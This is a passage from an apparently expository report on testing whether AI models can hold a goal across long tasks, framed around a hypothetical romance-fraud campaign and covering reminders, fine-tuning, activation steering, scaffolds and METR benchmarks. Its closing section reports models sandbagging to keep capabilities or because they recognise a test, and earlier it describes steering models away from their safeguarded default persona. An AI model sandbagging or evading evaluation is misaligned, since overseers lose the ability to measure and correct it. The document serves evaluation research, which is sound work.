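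The model could also write its own reminder. Testers would ask it to state its role, its goal and the current stage of the plan before each reply, and would keep the answer in the context. Zhu and Yuan's models could usually state the rule they had broken, so this might work without outside help. But a model that has already drifted may write down the wrong goal, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did at the end of one stock-trading run. Testers should save the model's first statement of the goal and compare later ones with it. Software can automate reminders, as in *Remember When It Matters* (2026), where a second model checks at fixed intervals whether the agent needs one.

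### A small sweep

Testing every combination of these choices would take too many runs, so an evaluator can start with one standard reminder and change one thing at a time. The suggested design below uses the full prompt, sent as a user message before every fifth reply, as the standard.

| Version | Text inserted | When | Sent as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | None | Never | None |
| Placebo | Neutral text as long as the full prompt | Every fifth reply | User message |
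| Standard | Full prompt | Every fifth reply | User message |
| Short | Two-sentence summary | Every fifth reply | User message |
| Frequent | Full prompt | Every reply | User message |
| Triggered | Full prompt | After a lapse | User message |
| System | Full prompt | Every fifth reply | System message |
| Self-written | Model's own statement of its goal | Every fifth reply | Left in its context |
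| Tailored | Note on what has slipped | After a lapse | User message |

Thirty runs of each version make 270 runs. To save time, each run could cover five of the campaign's 30 conversations, as long as those five include the point where the model usually drifts. All versions should use the same simulated teachers and the same rule for deleting old reminders.

With 30 runs per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two success rates is about 25 percentage points, so the sweep can find promising reminders but can't rank those with similar success rates. Testers should combine the best options and test the combination over whole campaigns with new simulated teachers.

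A placebo of neutral text separates the effect of restating the goal from the effect of any interruption. Ding and colleagues used one in their tests, but Leins and colleagues did not. An improvement from neutral text would also count against the claim that the model is incapable, because a fraudster can paste in text about gardening as easily as a restatement of the goal.

### Whether a reminded model is still the model under test

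An inability argument is about whether the harm can happen, so tests that restate the goal are relevant if the people or systems named in the claim could supply the reminders. A developer might object that these tests no longer measure the model, because the person giving the reminders supplies the persistence it lacks. That objection is fair if the question is how well the model keeps a goal unaided.

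The fraudster could clearly restate the goal during the campaign. In a campaign of 1,200 messages, the model writes about 600, so a reminder before every fifth reply means 120 reminders over six weeks, or about three a day. He could write one reminder and paste it in each time. For a tailored one, he could show another chatbot the latest messages and ask how the model had drifted. If he ran 300 campaigns at once, he would need more than 850 reminders a day, and an evaluator whose claim is about a fraudster without software or helpers could reasonably exclude that many.

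Restating the goal is harder to justify when the worry is a misaligned model acting alone, because no accomplice would be there to remind it. In that case, testers should count reminders that the model could write for itself, and they may use human-written reminders to stand in for a goal in the model's weights. But if the model stays on course only when a person diagnoses each lapse and writes the correction, the result is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

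## Fine-tuning and steering the model to keep its goal

The effect of fine-tuning lasts through every later conversation, whereas a reminder works only while it is in the context window, so someone has to keep supplying it. An evaluator can skip this step if the claim of incapability covers only a fraudster with an ordinary chat account. The evaluator can't skip it if the claim covers people who have the model's weights or can buy fine-tuning, or a misaligned model that acquired its goal in training.

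### A training run with a harmless goal

An evaluator can run this test without training a model to commit fraud. The model could play Tom, a retired gardener who befriends a simulated pen pal over 30 conversations and then persuades her to enter a vegetable show. As with the widower, the model has to keep up a false identity, win someone's trust and eventually change the subject.

The training data should be long conversations in which Tom stays on course. Before fine-tuning, the model may produce few of these, but testers can generate more with tailored notes like those Leins and colleagues used. The testers would keep the good conversations and delete the notes before training, so that the model learns to write the same replies without them.

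Testers can train the model to imitate these transcripts, or let it hold new conversations and reward replies that fit the role. The reward should also depend on whether the pen pal enters the show. If it covers only consistency, the model may learn to chat in character as Tom for six weeks without getting the pen pal to enter.

The final test should use goals, lengths and pressures absent from training. If the training conversations featured Tom and ended after ten sessions, the test could feature a chess player recruiting for a club and run for 30 sessions. The simulated partner might ask for help with her taxes or accuse the player of being a bot. To check many lengths quickly at first, testers can cut saved dialogues off at several points and reuse them, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did. But if those dialogues come from the untrained model, they won't contain the trained model's mistakes,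 so testers still need some complete campaigns.

### Training models to stay in character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred learning style, and a patient with a mental health condition. A known problem with simulated patients is that models tend to portray them as recovered after a few kind words from the therapist.

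A larger Llama model judged whether each line fitted the persona, and agreed with human raters on 75% to 90% of lines, depending on the role. The researchers compared three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to imitate transcripts. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trained it on existing lines labelled good or bad. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model held new conversations and received a reward for each line the judge approved. The table shows the average share of lines that fitted the persona.

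| Training | Chat partner | Student | Patient | Patient, 10-message conversations | Patient, 60-message conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| SFT | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| KTO | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Before fine-tuning, about a third of the patient's lines were out of character, even though the researchers reminded the model of its role at every step. PPO reduced that share to a tenth. An evaluator who tried only reminders would have badly underestimated the model, as would one who tried only SFT or KTO, since both made the patient less consistent than it was without fine-tuning.

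Reducing drift accounts for only part of the improvement. The untrained chat partner was more consistent in long conversations than in short ones, so PPO must have corrected some other fault in that role. Only the untrained patient became clearly less consistent as conversations got longer. PPO roughly halved that drop, from 0.17 to 0.08, but the trained scores appear to be based on about ten conversations at each length.

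The same type of judge supplied the reward and the main test score, and the test reused existing personas, so the results don't show that a model trained on one character would be steadier as another. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may also have discouraged reasonable changes of tone. That could be a problem when the widower has to bring up money.

Training did little harm to general ability. On a test of instruction following, the PPO model won 22.5% of comparisons and the original won 22.9%. Each role took two to three days of data generation on two high-end chips, then about ten hours of PPO on five. At a few dollars per chip-hour, that probably cost less than $1,000, although a much larger model would cost more. The trained model played the patient more consistently than an untrained Llama model almost nine times its size, which scored 0.64.

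### Learning from the model's own conversations

Imitation may work badly in long conversations because the transcripts contain few of the model's own mistakes. Once the trained model makes one, it faces a situation that its training did not cover. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *OSPD* by having a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learn from conversations it generated itself.

The researchers gave one copy of the model a character profile of about 2,000 tokens and another copy a summary of about 100 tokens. The copy with the summary wrote the replies. The copy with the full profile then estimated the probability of each next token, and the researchers trained the copy with the summary to match those estimates. Practice conversations lasted up to 40 turns.

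When the researchers lengthened the test conversations from 10 to 60 turns, this model's consistency fell by 5.2 points out of 100, compared with 12 points for their own version of Abdulhai and colleagues' method and 22 for SFT. The new method therefore kept most of its benefit 20 turns beyond the conversation length used in training.

Xu and colleagues also tested the model on characters it had not trained on. On a five-point scale, its score dropped by 0.08 for characters from familiar genres and by 0.20 for those from new ones, but remained ahead of the other methods. However, they used a standard benchmark rather than 60-turn conversations, and they did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied.

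Some of what the model learned was information about the characters, since the summary left out much of their knowledge, style and history. This is useful to an evaluator worried about a misaligned model because it partly imitates a character that exists in the weights as well as in the prompt.

Fine-tuning does not always help. *Point of Order* (2025) reports that in simulations of civic deliberation, fine-tuning cut the average change in how recognisable each speaker was from 0.128 to 0.080, but improved only 12 of 18 comparisons. *CustomerSim* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for persona adherence has concerned fictional characters, not roles with a task to complete, so there is less evidence about goals than about characters. None of these experiments trained a model to pursue a goal like Tom's vegetable show through 30 separate conversations.

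Some developers already train models for long role-play. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a role-play dataset, a benchmark that penalises breaks in character, and further training on feedback from real users. A fraudster who chose a model trained this way might not need to fine-tune it.

### Finding and limiting the Assistant Axis

Someone with a model's weights can also steer it without training it, by altering its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Lu and colleagues did this to keep models in their default Assistant character.

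They first had three open-weight models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant lay near the sober end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as a direction:

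v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the fully played roles

A reply's position along this direction indicates how Assistant-like the model is while writing it. Models stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations of at most 15 turns, while Ding and colleagues found drift in much longer sessions.

The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This kind of drift therefore looks more like a response to the current topic than gradual deterioration, and changing the topic might reverse it.

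To prevent the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the model's position, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is a layer's activation, h·v is its position along the axis (with v scaled to length 1), and τ is the floor. If the position is below the floor, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to the floor; otherwise, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their earlier role-play data and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

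Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a role to draw out harmful answers. The models lost no overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose the best of many settings partly based on these same tests, so capping could hurt performance more on other tasks. None of the four tests involved a long project. The models were not frontier models, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

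### When leaving the Assistant makes a model more dangerous

Lu and colleagues also put models in a role and then asked them a harmful question. The further the role took a model from the Assistant, the more often the model tended to answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to weaken a safeguard, and the new character then determines how the model behaves.

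This kind of drift is therefore not evidence that a model is incapable. In the fraud case, the drift that would reassure an evaluator is from the widower back to the Assistant. One of Lu and colleagues' conversations shows how this can happen. Qwen gave unethical advice when a user told it to play an information broker who arranged insider trading. After the user made several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen had returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated attempts.

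Someone with the weights could try to block that return. Lu and colleagues point out that a small change to their formula, setting a ceiling in place of a floor, would keep a model away from the Assistant. They did not test whether this could keep a model in a chosen character for long. But when they pushed Qwen moderately away from the Assistant and told it to act as a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. When they pushed harder, its answers became mystical and much less useful to a fraudster. Testers would therefore need to try several strengths.

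An evaluator could also steer the model towards a particular character. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a method that trains the model's internal representation of a persona to match the correct response at every turn.

If steering fails, fine-tuning may still work. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless given a password. They found that fine-tuning was the best way to recover those abilities and that steering was ineffective.

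### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches one

A developer could object that fine-tuning taught the model to keep its goal, so the result doesn't show what the model could do before. The objection doesn't matter if the worry is a fraudster who has the weights and can afford the same training, because he gets a model that keeps its goal either way. It does matter if the worry is a misaligned model acting alone, which may never receive such training.

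Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest looking at what the untrained model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. If it occasionally succeeds, training may only make those successes more common. They illustrate this with reward training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, for which the ideal result is:

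new probability of y = original probability of y × exp(R ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here y is a response, R is its reward, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training can make a rare response common if its reward is high, but a response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however large the reward.

For a six-week campaign, testers should sample individual replies as well as whole runs. Suppose each reply has an independent 98% chance of staying in role. The model would get through 600 replies without a lapse about once in 184,000 campaigns, so 1,000 trial runs would probably all fail. But if the fraudster generated three drafts of each reply and sent one that stayed in role, more than 99% of campaigns would have no lapse. Real lapses are not independent, since a message that causes one bad draft may cause three.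 Still, the example shows how a model can fail nearly every full campaign even though it can usually produce the right behaviour at each step. Li and Liu treat long tasks as a harder case because success may depend on a search that preserves good intermediate steps.

The amount of training a model needs is also evidence of whether it already had the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between an untrained and a fully fine-tuned model, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A change that small leaves little room to store a new skill. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that by the tenth pass through the data, a model had finished learning medical facts it already half knew, but it was still learning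 unfamiliar ones through the twentieth.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model absorbs from its training data:

excess description length = sum over all examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the right answer. If the model already has the ability, the average information it absorbs per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. If training has to build the ability, that average may rise at first. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, teaching a model a component skill in advance made the average fall steadily instead of rising at first, and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet apply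 to methods like PPO.

Published persona experiments can't show whether fine-tuning taught the model to hold a goal or drew on an ability it already had, because the researchers weren't trying to minimize training data. Abdulhai and colleagues trained on about 39,000 lines of dialogue, and Xu and colleagues drew on a collection of nearly 18,000 characters. For Tom, testers could train separate copies of the model on 10, 100 and 1,000 conversations and test each copy on other goals. If training on ten conversations about vegetables also helped the model keep its goal as the chess player, it could probably hold a goal already. If the model needed thousands of conversations and improved only as Tom, the training probably taught it that role.

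Redwood Research gives a reason to keep the training and test tasks separate. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt, so a model's success on the exact task it was trained on would not show that it had the skill beforehand. But if the claim of incapability covers someone with the weights, poor transfer between tasks does little to support it, because that person could train the model directly on the widower persona.

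### What an outsider can conclude without the weights

An outside evaluator who can reach a closed model only through an API has roughly the same access as an ordinary user, so they can still test a claim about ordinary users. If the developer sells fine-tuning, the evaluator can pay to train the model on Tom. Otherwise, they can sample several drafts of each reply, or run the training on an open-weight model of similar ability. If that model quickly becomes steady, the closed one might too. If it doesn't, the evaluator learns much less, because the patient's results depended heavily on the training method.

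If an outside evaluator can keep the model on the plan just by choosing among drafts, then anyone with the same access and patience could too, including someone who also holds the weights. If the evaluator fails, they can report only something like: "Better prompts, reminders and repeated drafts did not stop the drift. We did not test fine-tuning or steering, so our result does not apply to anyone who obtains the weights or to a goal the model acquired in training." To extend the claim to those cases, the developer would have to run the training itself, or accept the evaluator's training data and let the evaluator test the resulting model.

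## Building an agent scaffold that keeps track of the goal

An outside evaluator who can't change a model's weights can still change the software around it. An agent scaffold can store the goal, the plan and a record of progress outside the model, and load them at the start of every conversation.

### What the parts do and where the goal gets lost

Suppose a museum wants a model to write a guidebook to its 600 clocks, covering 20 clocks in each of 30 sessions. The book is for visitors aged eight to eleven, every clock gets one page, and every claim needs a source in the museum's archive. Each session starts with an empty context window. The table lists scaffold parts that could replace memory between sessions.

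| Part | Use in the guidebook project | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal statement | A file with the museum's full instructions, which the model can't edit | The software doesn't load it in later sessions |
| Progress notes | A list of finished pages, decisions and open questions | The model writes notes and never rereads them |
| Planner | Divides the book into rooms, then into clocks | The model completes the plan and neglects the purpose of the book |
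| Checker | A second model compares each page with the goal statement | It checks the sources but not the reading level |
| Compaction | Replaces the first half of a long session with a summary | The summary omits a requirement |
| Fresh context | Starts each session with only the goal, the plan and the latest notes | The model lacks something it learned earlier |

In the first session, the model reads the museum's instructions and ends by writing a note for the next session: "One page per clock, cite the archive." The note leaves out that the readers are children. If the second session loads only this note, the model has no reason to write for children, and by the tenth session it is explaining anchor escapements in the language of clock historians. A checker that reads the same note approves every page because every page has a source. The result looks like goal drift, but the scaffold caused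 it by loading only the note and not the original instructions.

Errors of this kind accumulate when each session's notes are based only on the previous session's. If each handover has a 98% chance of preserving a requirement, the chance that all 29 preserve it is 0.98^29, or about 56%. When every session also loads the original file, one bad set of notes can't remove the requirement from later sessions. The museum must update the file if its requirements change, since an outdated reminder can keep a model following a cancelled rule, as Zhu and Yuan found.

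The checker should look for omissions as well as mistakes. In Arike and colleagues' trading tests, models drifted more by failing to sell unsuitable stocks than by buying them. A model writing the guidebook could likewise skip every clock that is hard to research without writing a bad page, so the checker needs the museum's inventory as well as the latest page.

Testers can easily check compaction separately by giving the summary to a fresh copy of the model, asking it to state the goal, and comparing the answer with the original file. Compaction made almost no difference to the models' manner in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, but a summary that preserves manner can still omit a requirement.

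Even the way a scaffold labels a conversation can affect drift. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, had pairs of models talk to each other, with one of them playing an assigned character. Their software stored each message with its speaker's name, then relabelled the whole history as "self" and "partner" for whichever model was about to reply. To measure drift, they asked about the character's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and at intervals during it:

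drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(answer at turn t))

Here E converts an answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Luo and Laban compared the relabelled history with a standard one and kept everything else the same. They used 50 characters and three conversations for each. Relabelling reduced drift in all three models. Human reviewers also found that it eliminated "echoing", in which one model gradually mirrors the other. These conversations had at most 20 messages, so the size of the benefit over 1,200 messages is unknown. But testers who used the standard labels would have blamed the models for some drift that the software caused.

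### Agents that ran a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested a simple scaffold on a long but easy job. The model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. It had to order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash, for up to 2,000 messages. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could read and write to a scratchpad and two databases.

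Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476. Every model tested had runs that collapsed, and on average every model stopped selling before the end.

Most collapses began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the model assumed the goods had already arrived. They came later in the day, so its attempt to stock the machine failed. A person would have waited or looked again, but in its shortest run Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Whenever the model stopped using its tools, the software sent it a message to continue its mission, without restating the mission or mentioning the inventory. A checker that compared the model's account of events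 with the actual stock might have rescued the run, but Backlund and Petersson didn't try one.

The memory tools helped less than they might have. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back, though Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing itself may have helped it reason. Providing a memory tool doesn't ensure that a model will read its notes, so testers can check the logs or have the software load the notes automatically.

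Backlund and Petersson argue that long input doesn't fully explain the collapses. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up and its input stopped growing. When they varied GPT-4o mini's memory between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, the model did worse with more memory, but it still deteriorated with 10,000. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day the model stopped selling was only 0.17.

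That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days but took 111 days to fill its memory. Without it, the correlation among the other eight is about 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't prove that a full memory causes collapse, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will take more days both to fill its memory and to collapse. Sonnet's timing is better evidence, but it rules out only growing length as the cause. Once the memory was full, the oldest messages began to drop out of it, and a model that never rereads its notes has no other record of them.

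These results come from early-2025 models, and the benchmark has several successors. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and has an Arena version in which agents compete, each with one machine, while newer benchmarks cover supermarkets and online stores. *AutoVend* also points out that a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so some newer tests score progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions. An evaluator studying drift needs that kind of record, because an agent can pursue its goal steadily and still lose money through bad pricing.

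### METR's difficulty in setting an upper limit

In 2024, METR tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasoned before answering. A small amount of work on the scaffold raised its scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had access for only about ten days, and it concluded that it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do.

An evaluator who builds a scaffold for a drifting model may not know whether a better one would improve the results. If the model did much better with the third version than with the second, it might do better again with a fourth. As with prompts, it is safer to stop only after several different changes have made no difference.

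METR has since made this work routine. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first try a model on a small development set, where they choose among scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex and fix spurious failures. They then run the chosen set-up six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The resulting measure, the 50% time horizon, is often misread as the length of time an agent can work alone. It is a measure of difficulty, based on how long skilled people need for a task. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

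success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That rate is an average across tasks, so the model's chance on a particular task of that length can be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

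Time horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had lacked time to improve the scaffold for o1-preview, but by 2026 the problem was that its tasks were too short to measure the longest horizons reliably.

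*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of results on 20 November. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

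Work inside companies may also be harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's reconstruction, and the tasks differ in more than messiness, but a gap that large is a reason not to convert a time horizon directly into weeks of steady work.

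METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. So the campaign's six-week length is a poor guide to its difficulty. If a stranger could write each reply well after reading a page of notes, the campaign is a series of short tasks, and a scaffold that supplies the notes may be enough. The campaign is a long task in METR's sense only if later replies depend on things that nobody could easily write down.

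### Proofs that took days or weeks

Mathematics provides some of the clearest recent examples of AI agents keeping to one goal for days. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes earlier attempts in which the agents had some success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent with no memory of the previous day could use the graph to look up what still needed proof. An evaluator who had stopped after the early attempts would have had good evidence of drift, but would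 have wrongly concluded that the model was incapable of the task.

People gave these agents little direction. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early. They built on human work, following a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof and adapting 106 files from two existing Lean projects.

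Axiom Math, an AI company, used far more human direction when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes 24 days in which engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and publish the blueprint that the agents started from. The project is strong evidence of what people and agents can do together in 24 days, but it doesn't show how long the agents would have kept to the goal alone.

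A team in China had already worked on parts of the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria. Han (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes one run that lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of compactions. The system's map of the proof recorded failed routes as well as successful ones, so agents wouldn't repeat the failed ones. Outside mathematics, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents worked over nearly 2,000 sessions to write a program that translates C code into a form computers can run.

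| Project | Length | What people supplied | Shared record of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | A one-line goal, occasional priorities and encouragement | Graph of theorems |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | A blueprint and direction by engineers and mathematicians | Blueprint and Lean code |
| FormaTheoria | Longest run 9.17 days | Decisions on doubtful points | Map of the proof, including failed routes |
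| C compiler | Nearly 2,000 sessions | The task, with no active intervention during the work | Shared code |

These projects make it hard to argue that current AI systems can't pursue a goal for more than a few hours. No single agent had to remember the goal for the whole project, because the shared record preserved it.

### Why a proof may not predict steadiness in a social task

Lean rejects an invalid step even when the agent that wrote it has lost track of the goal, and the agent can then try again. A long correspondence has no such check. The agent can't withdraw a message once the other person has read it, and a mistake in the second week may have no visible effect until the fifth. The other person can also change the subject, as the teacher does when she asks for help with her pension letter, while the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem stays the same.

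The available evidence suggests these differences matter. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when testers judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals, which is closer to what a friendship requires.

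A social task could also be easier than a proof in some ways, because a friend may overlook an odd message, while a single missing step leaves a proof incomplete. Whether a model can complete a proof is therefore weak evidence about whether it could keep up a false identity for six weeks.

Tests of influence over several conversations would be more relevant. Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the agent tests in Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 include a section on malicious influence campaigns. Anyone citing such a test for or against the drift argument should first check whether its conversations formed a linked series with the same target. Ten separate attempts to persuade ten people test persuasion but not persistence. In a linked series, it matters whether the model had notes from earlier conversations. If it had none,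 a failure in the fifth conversation may only mean that the model lacked information about the first four. A campaign of posts to a simulated social network is also a different task from a long friendship with one person, even if both last six weeks.

### Checking what the scaffold and its operator contributed

A scaffold can also make a model look steadier than it is. If a model is writing a museum guidebook and a curator rewrites its plan every Monday and throws away the weak pages, a good guidebook is evidence of what the curator and the model can do together. A critic who cites it as proof that the model alone can hold a goal for 30 sessions overestimates the model, which is the opposite mistake to under-elicitation.

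Testers can estimate the curator's contribution by logging every intervention, then repeating the project with a fixed message such as "Please continue" in place of each one. If the guidebook gets much worse, the curator was supplying judgement as well as encouragement. Testers can also put a weaker model in the same scaffold. If it does about as well, most of the steadiness probably comes from the files and the checker.

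Testers can find out which parts matter by running ablations, in which they remove a part and measure the loss. Removing one part at a time can mislead them, because one part may make up for the loss of another. Suppose 90% of pages meet the museum's requirements with the full scaffold, 88% without the notes, 87% without the checker and 45% without either. Removing either one alone makes it look unnecessary, although the project fails when both are missing. Testing every combination of the six parts in the guidebook example would take 64 versions. A smaller design uses 14: the full scaffold, the plain model, six versions that each lack one part and six that each have only one.

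In November 2026, Anthropic came close to an ablation of the Fermat project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a rerun without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. A team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, used a general-purpose database to claim tasks and share notes. They finished the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens as the original project.

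The rerun suggests that a capable enough team doesn't need the specialised platform or the researcher's priorities. But it also used far more agents, running on an early version of a newer model. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved. During the run, the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, about one every 90 minutes, each encouraging it to keep going. To measure the effect of the platform alone, the researchers would have to give the August model the same materials with and without the platform.

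The comparison should include a simple set-up as well as an elaborate one. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often use several agents where one would perform better, and describes teams that spent months on complex designs before discovering what better prompting of a single agent could do. If the model stays on course with just a goal file and automatic notes, that refutes the claim that it can't, and testers don't need to add a planner, a checker or a second agent.

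As with reminders, a scaffold's help counts only if the people or systems named in the claim could provide it. If the claim is about a misaligned model acting alone, a notes file would usually count, but a curator who corrects the plan every week would not.

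## Testing whether the drift is sandbagging

Suppose the testers have given the model a clear prompt, regular reminders and a file for notes, and in the fourth week the widower still avoids the subject of money and suggests that the teacher see a financial adviser. The model may be unable to hold the goal for that long, or able to only with help that the testers haven't tried. It may also be able to hold the goal already, but be sandbagging because it has recognised a test. All three would produce the same transcript, but the model is incapable only in the first case.

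### Why reminders may not work on a sandbagging model

Reminders, prompts and notes supply the goal or make it more prominent. A sandbagging model already has the goal but has a reason not to pursue it, and repeating the goal doesn't remove that reason. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, models could usually state the rule they had just broken, but a sandbagging model could do that too.

A more forceful prompt might even increase sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Goals in the system prompt significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour, and the example of strong wording was "Your only goal is X". The prompt that nearly eliminated drift in the stock-trading test used almost the same words. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness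 in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about an evaluation's consequences can cause models to underperform even if they were not trained to deceive. Testers should therefore remove anything from the mock campaign that reveals what will happen if the model scores well.

A refusal is easier to deal with than sandbagging because the model underperforms openly. Using a helpful-only version of the model should remove refusals and reluctance, but it may not remove sandbagging. Reluctance here means that safety training makes the messages half-hearted, without the model trying to mislead anyone about its ability.

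Testers can also count refusals as successes. OpenAI, as quoted in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, does this to get a conservative upper bound on what a model can do. If 290 of 300 mock campaigns failed through drift and 10 through refusal, this method would give an upper estimate of 3.3%, which is too high to support a claim that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

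Sometimes a different model has written the reply. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how Claude Fable 5 hands requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user it has done so. Fraud isn't on that list, but testers should still check which model wrote each reply before they look for sandbagging.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

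Researchers can't easily study sandbagging in ordinary models because they rarely know what a model could have done. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

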